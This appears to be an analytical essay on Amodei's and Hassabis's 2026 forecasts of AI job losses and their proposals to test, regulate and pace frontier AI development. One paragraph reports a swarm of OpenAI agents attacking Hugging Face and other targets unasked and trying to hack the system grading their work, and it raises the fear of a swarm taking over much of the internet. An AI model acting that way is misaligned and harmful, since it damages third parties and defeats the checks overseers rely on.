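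Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, said AI would create jobs, especially for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers. Two executives said companies would use AI as an excuse for layoffs they were already planning, according to *‘Jobs, jobs, jobs’ the AI mantra in Davos* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. If so, counts of layoffs blamed on AI will overstate its effect. BlackRock's chief operating officer said the asset manager wanted to grow while keeping its headcount flat. This is a more useful clue, because such a policy means fewer new jobs even if nobody is laid off.

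### Fewer hires, few layoffs

An employer can halve its junior staff without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer people. Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees and promotes each of them after two years, so it promotes 50 a year and hires 50 to replace them. If it starts hiring only 25 a year, it will have 75 juniors after one year and 50 after two, and the reduction won't appear in layoff figures.

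The most reassuring evidence came from Amodei's own company. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment was no worse among workers in jobs with many tasks that Claude is used to automate than among less exposed workers. Overall unemployment was 4.2%, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet*, thinks this undermines the size and timing of Amodei's original forecast.

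The comparison is evidence against any claim that mass unemployment had begun. But it can easily miss the people Amodei was most worried about, because graduates who have never had an office job have no previous occupation to be classified under. McCrory himself noted that hiring of young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had slowed over the past year.

Employment among young workers in fields highly exposed to AI has fallen 13% since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Jobs at Risk* (2026), with the disruption concentrated in entry-level and routine work. Stanford's "Canaries in the Coal Mine" reported the same figure in 2025 for people aged 22 to 25. The study used payroll records and allowed for shocks that hit a whole company, such as a lost contract. That makes AI a more plausible cause, but the study can't rule out every other shock that hits one occupation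 across many companies. For example, software firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, which would have hurt junior programmers even without AI.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a similar pattern across all white-collar work. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, they calculated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. They attributed the shortfall to hires that companies never made, and named AI as a possible cause.

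In April 2023, the starting date, GPT-4 was a month old and few companies had built anything on it, so AI can't explain much of the early decline. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall and everyone affected was unemployed, that would add only about 0.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

Call centres should be among the first places to show large losses, since chatbots do much the same work. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. The fall, less than 2% a year, began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, the industry association says its firms added about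 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times.

### Did Amodei change his mind?

In May 2026 Amodei seemed to soften his position. Speaking beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal in total. People might likewise buy much more legal work if it were cheaper. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who spends less time reviewing routine documents and more time understanding what the client wants, which also improves the service.

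Whether this saves jobs depends on how much more people buy. If 100 lawyers each become ten times as productive, all of them keep their jobs only if clients want ten times as much legal work. If clients want three times as much, 30 lawyers can do it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented the remarks as a change of narrative and wondered whether Amodei had new evidence or had found the old message politically damaging. But Amodei had made the argument before. In January he told The Wall Street Journal that engineers who did only 10% of the work would still have a job, but that this wouldn't last forever. In May he again warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption". In a June essay he wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss, perhaps as an intrinsic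 property of the technology. He had changed his emphasis for an audience of bankers and reporters and then largely returned to his earlier one, though the June essay gave no number or date for the losses.

### Figures that would settle it

The best available proxy for Amodei's "entry-level white-collar jobs" is employment of people in their early twenties in the office jobs most exposed to AI. For his forecast to be right, that employment would have to be down by about half by mid-2030, with US unemployment at 10% or more. Even if the whole 13% fall since 2022 counts towards the half, employment would have to fall by about 15% a year from December 2026, compared with about 3.5% a year so far. Amodei expects the losses to accelerate, so a slow start doesn't refute his forecast. But if the fall is still less than a quarter in mid-2028 and unemployment is still under 5%, most of what he predicted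 would have to happen in the remaining two years.

Hassabis's forecast runs to about January 2031, or until AGI arrives if that is sooner. It allows for weak junior hiring, so the 13% isn't evidence against it. For the forecast to be right, young people must find other work that pays at least as well. Revelio found that in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call centre workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. If that becomes the usual result in exposed occupations before AGI, he will have been wrong about the better jobs even if unemployment stays low.

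## Whether AI development can be slowed by agreement

Amodei and Hassabis both told the Davos audience they would like AI to arrive more slowly. Hassabis, who raised it first, thought "a slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting" might help society get things right, though it would take some coordination. "I prefer your timelines," Amodei answered. "I'll concede." At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AI took a little longer. "I would prefer that," Hassabis replied, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

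Both men also rejected doomerism, but their optimism depended on having that extra time. Amodei thought something might go wrong if companies raced ahead without guardrails, and Hassabis wasn't sure that researchers would get the time they needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same could be said of Hassabis, who mostly appealed to human ingenuity.

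Taken at their word, Amodei and Hassabis would each rather slow down together than win the race. If they preferred to win, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by breaking a promise to slow down. With their stated preferences, each only needs to be sure that the other is slowing down too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. But one player who prefers to race can keep everyone racing, and neither man could speak for OpenAI or for the American or Chinese government.

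### Hassabis and international institutions

At Davos, Hassabis called for minimum safety standards that every country would apply before anyone deployed an AI system, because the technology crosses borders. In the Paris conversation published by Gee, he had suggested two international bodies. A joint laboratory modeled on CERN, where many countries share the cost and results of particle physics research, would do the last and most dangerous research on AGI. An agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

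Each precedent has an obvious weakness. Countries share particle physics easily because it gives nobody a military or commercial advantage, whereas AGI would give its owner both. The atomic agency can count uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and hard to hide, but anyone can copy a trained model onto a disk. Inspectors could count chips and data centers instead, which makes inspection more plausible. It could still fail, as it did when North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and built nuclear weapons. Minton Beddoes said that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are".

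Hassabis also told Bloomberg that week that he would support a pause if every company and every country joined. This commits him to very little, because getting everyone to join is the hard part, but it does show that he would stop racing if he could be sure everyone else had stopped.

### Amodei and the chips

Amodei asked why, if AI could beat humans at everything in one or two years, developers shouldn't slow down to Hassabis's timeline. He answered that authoritarian rivals, notably China, were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce. But he said the US could slow its rivals without an agreement by refusing to sell them advanced chips. The race would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

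In 2025 he had made much the same case by describing a lead as a buffer. A country that is well ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety and still come first, which a country level with its rival can't do.

How much American labs could slow down depends on the size of their lead over Chinese labs. Suppose the lead is one year, Porat's lowest estimate. If American labs needed two years to build powerful AI and Chinese labs needed three, the American labs could take one extra year before the Chinese labs caught up. To take five years in total, the low end of the range Hassabis gave at Davos, they would need a three-year lead. So chip controls would have to triple the lead, and American labs would have to use all of it.

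US policy was moving the other way. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Minton Beddoes summarised the administration's reasoning, which was that the sales would bind Chinese buyers into American supply chains. Amodei thought that reasoning made sense for telecoms but not for AI. He compared the chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing made a profit on the casings.

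Most uses of an H200 are harmless, which isn't true of a nuclear weapon. Amodei's comparison works only if the same chips will soon run something as dangerous as a weapon. He believes they will, but he needs to show it, and people with longer timelines can reasonably weigh the sale differently. The administration's argument also has a problem, because dependence gives the US leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply later, and a buyer who expects that will stockpile chips and develop its own.

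Porat made the related point in 2025 that countries which can't get American technology will find other partners. This is a good reason to sell to countries choosing between suppliers, but a weak reason to sell to China. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei tried to accommodate Porat's point by proposing a coalition of democracies that would share chips freely among themselves, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. A country that wanted to deal with both sides would still have to choose between them.

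China also makes its own chips, and export controls give it more reason to improve them. Amodei's answer was to deny it chipmaking machines as well, and he supported two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. In May Anthropic argued that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power and that export controls helped to protect that lead. Even if that's right, China can still compete with fewer chips, and Amodei's conclusion follows only if China falls so far behind that American labs can stop worrying about it.

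The last step of his argument was the weakest, because even without China the race would include OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, none of which was on stage. By September Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

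Minton Beddoes replied more simply, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei said they couldn't, because of China. But his argument shows only that a big slowdown by one company or country might give the lead to someone worse, not that a few weeks' delay by a leading company would.

### From testing to slowing down

In his June essay, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, but he didn't ask for a slowdown. Outsiders would have to test the models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a release. He thought stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves".

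Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were at the G7 summit with Trump that month, as a photograph in Fortune (2026) shows. In July Hassabis was still asking the US to take the first step towards international standards, which suggests that the summit had not settled the matter. He proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry and modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Frontier labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

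On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). People could sign it without agreeing on when to use those tools.

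Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and said that labs had to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

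He also said he hadn't supported the calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act for themselves in any serious way, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Now they had plenty to study, and he thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of that length is much easier to defend than the slowdown he had wished for at Davos, since a lead of a year or two might be enough to allow it.

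Amodei's plan had three parts. Labs would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and the US would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately. At Davos, Amodei had treated chip controls as what would make a slowdown possible. In September he still wanted them, but he no longer thought the steps had to come in order.

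Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the direction, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The US government was less keen, and days earlier the Treasury had told the labs, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei gave Minton Beddoes the same answer.

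David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI czar but still an adviser, said the labs should slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but they pay only after the damage is done, so it's a poor remedy for damage larger than they could pay for. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggested that the fears were overblown and "becoming a panic", so he may not have thought damage on that scale was likely.

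Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected from the other side that the industry shouldn't police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader has an interest in freezing everyone's position. That's a reason to keep Amodei from writing the rules, but it doesn't make the rules wrong, and he was asking governments to impose them on Anthropic too. For now, the industry is policing itself, under a voluntary accord the labs signed at the White House on 29 September.

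### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted labs to assess the risks of every frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, since a model can go wrong or be stolen before release. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government agencies or testers they licensed could stop a training run as well as a release under the proposal. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train. Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

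The most original proposal was to limit the speed of AI self-improvement by making a lab wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Staff could keep working with the older model in the meantime, so the wait would hardly slow a lab that produced two models a year. But if AI became able to build its successor in a few days, which is the case Amodei fears, the rule would limit a lab to four to six generations a year.

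Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. It also delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of commercial pressure. That seems right, and Anthropic's choice is evidence for both sides of the exchange at Davos. Anthropic could slow down alone, as Minton Beddoes had said, and it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. But it wasn't willing to slow down as much on its own as it thought everyone should under an agreement. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September, according to Parekh.

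Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would get rules that start-ups couldn't afford to follow. He had a point about fixed costs, but Amodei's rules were for frontier models, and training one already costs far more than most start-ups have. The charge is more convincing when a company is trying to join the frontier. In one respect, it may also fit Hassabis's plan better than Amodei's, because the labs would pay for the body that tested them and help design its early tests.

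Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits the same day, but did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

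### How close the two plans are

| | Hassabis, July 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An industry-funded standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Government agencies or testers they license, plus outside evaluators inside the labs |
| What is compulsory | Nothing at first; later, passing the tests before US release | Risk assessments, testing, evaluators and a 60-to-90-day wait |
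| Who can halt a model | The tests could keep it off the US market; the body could also coordinate a slowdown | The government, which could stop release or training |

Both men now want outsiders to test frontier models, expect the tests to become compulsory and accept that labs may have to slow down. Each has also moved towards the other's starting point. Hassabis began with international institutions and now wants the US to go first. Amodei used to stress how hard an agreement with China would be to enforce, but now wants the US to seek one. Hassabis would accept a universal pause and Amodei rejects one, so it's a little odd that Amodei has the stricter plan, which includes the power to stop training.

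The biggest remaining difference is when the checks happen. Hassabis's tests come just before release, but the self-improvement loop runs inside the lab, where a company can use a model for months without selling it. Unless the body he proposes used its power to coordinate a slowdown, it could pass every released model and still miss the acceleration. Amodei's plan covers that gap, but it gives a government agency much more power over private research. Hassabis's July plan also leaves out chip controls, which Amodei still considers essential. According to Parekh, Amodei has disagreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang about China all year.

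### What a verifiable agreement would need

An agreement with China would first need a limit that both sides could check. In September Amodei suggested either capping the computing power that labs use for capabilities research or blocking models that became too capable for their safeguards. By November he preferred the second option because it rewards labs for making models safer, but it's harder to verify. Inspectors can estimate computing power from chips, buildings and electricity, but they have to get inside the lab to test what a model can do, and trust that the lab has shown them its best one.

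Export controls may also make it harder to count China's chips. If Chinese labs used mainly American chips, the US could start from sales records. The more China relies on chips it makes itself, the less outsiders know about how many it has. Export controls, Amodei's preferred substitute for an agreement, could therefore make an agreement more difficult. This isn't a decisive argument for selling H200s to China, since the chips would also speed up Chinese labs.

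Some of the preparation doesn't require much trust. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity to carry them out. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but each side would still choose what to report.

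Someone would also have to enforce the limit. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that Amodei's coalition can't govern a global risk, and calls for a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. China would have more reason to accept such a body than rules written by a coalition designed to outcompete it, but the US might not let the body stop an American training run.

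In September, Amodei offered the closest thing to a working inspection system, with outside evaluators working inside the lab. Anthropic has let in METR, an American non-profit. A treaty would require Chinese labs to admit inspectors whom Washington trusted and Anthropic to admit inspectors whom Beijing trusted, without either group taking home secrets about how to build better models.
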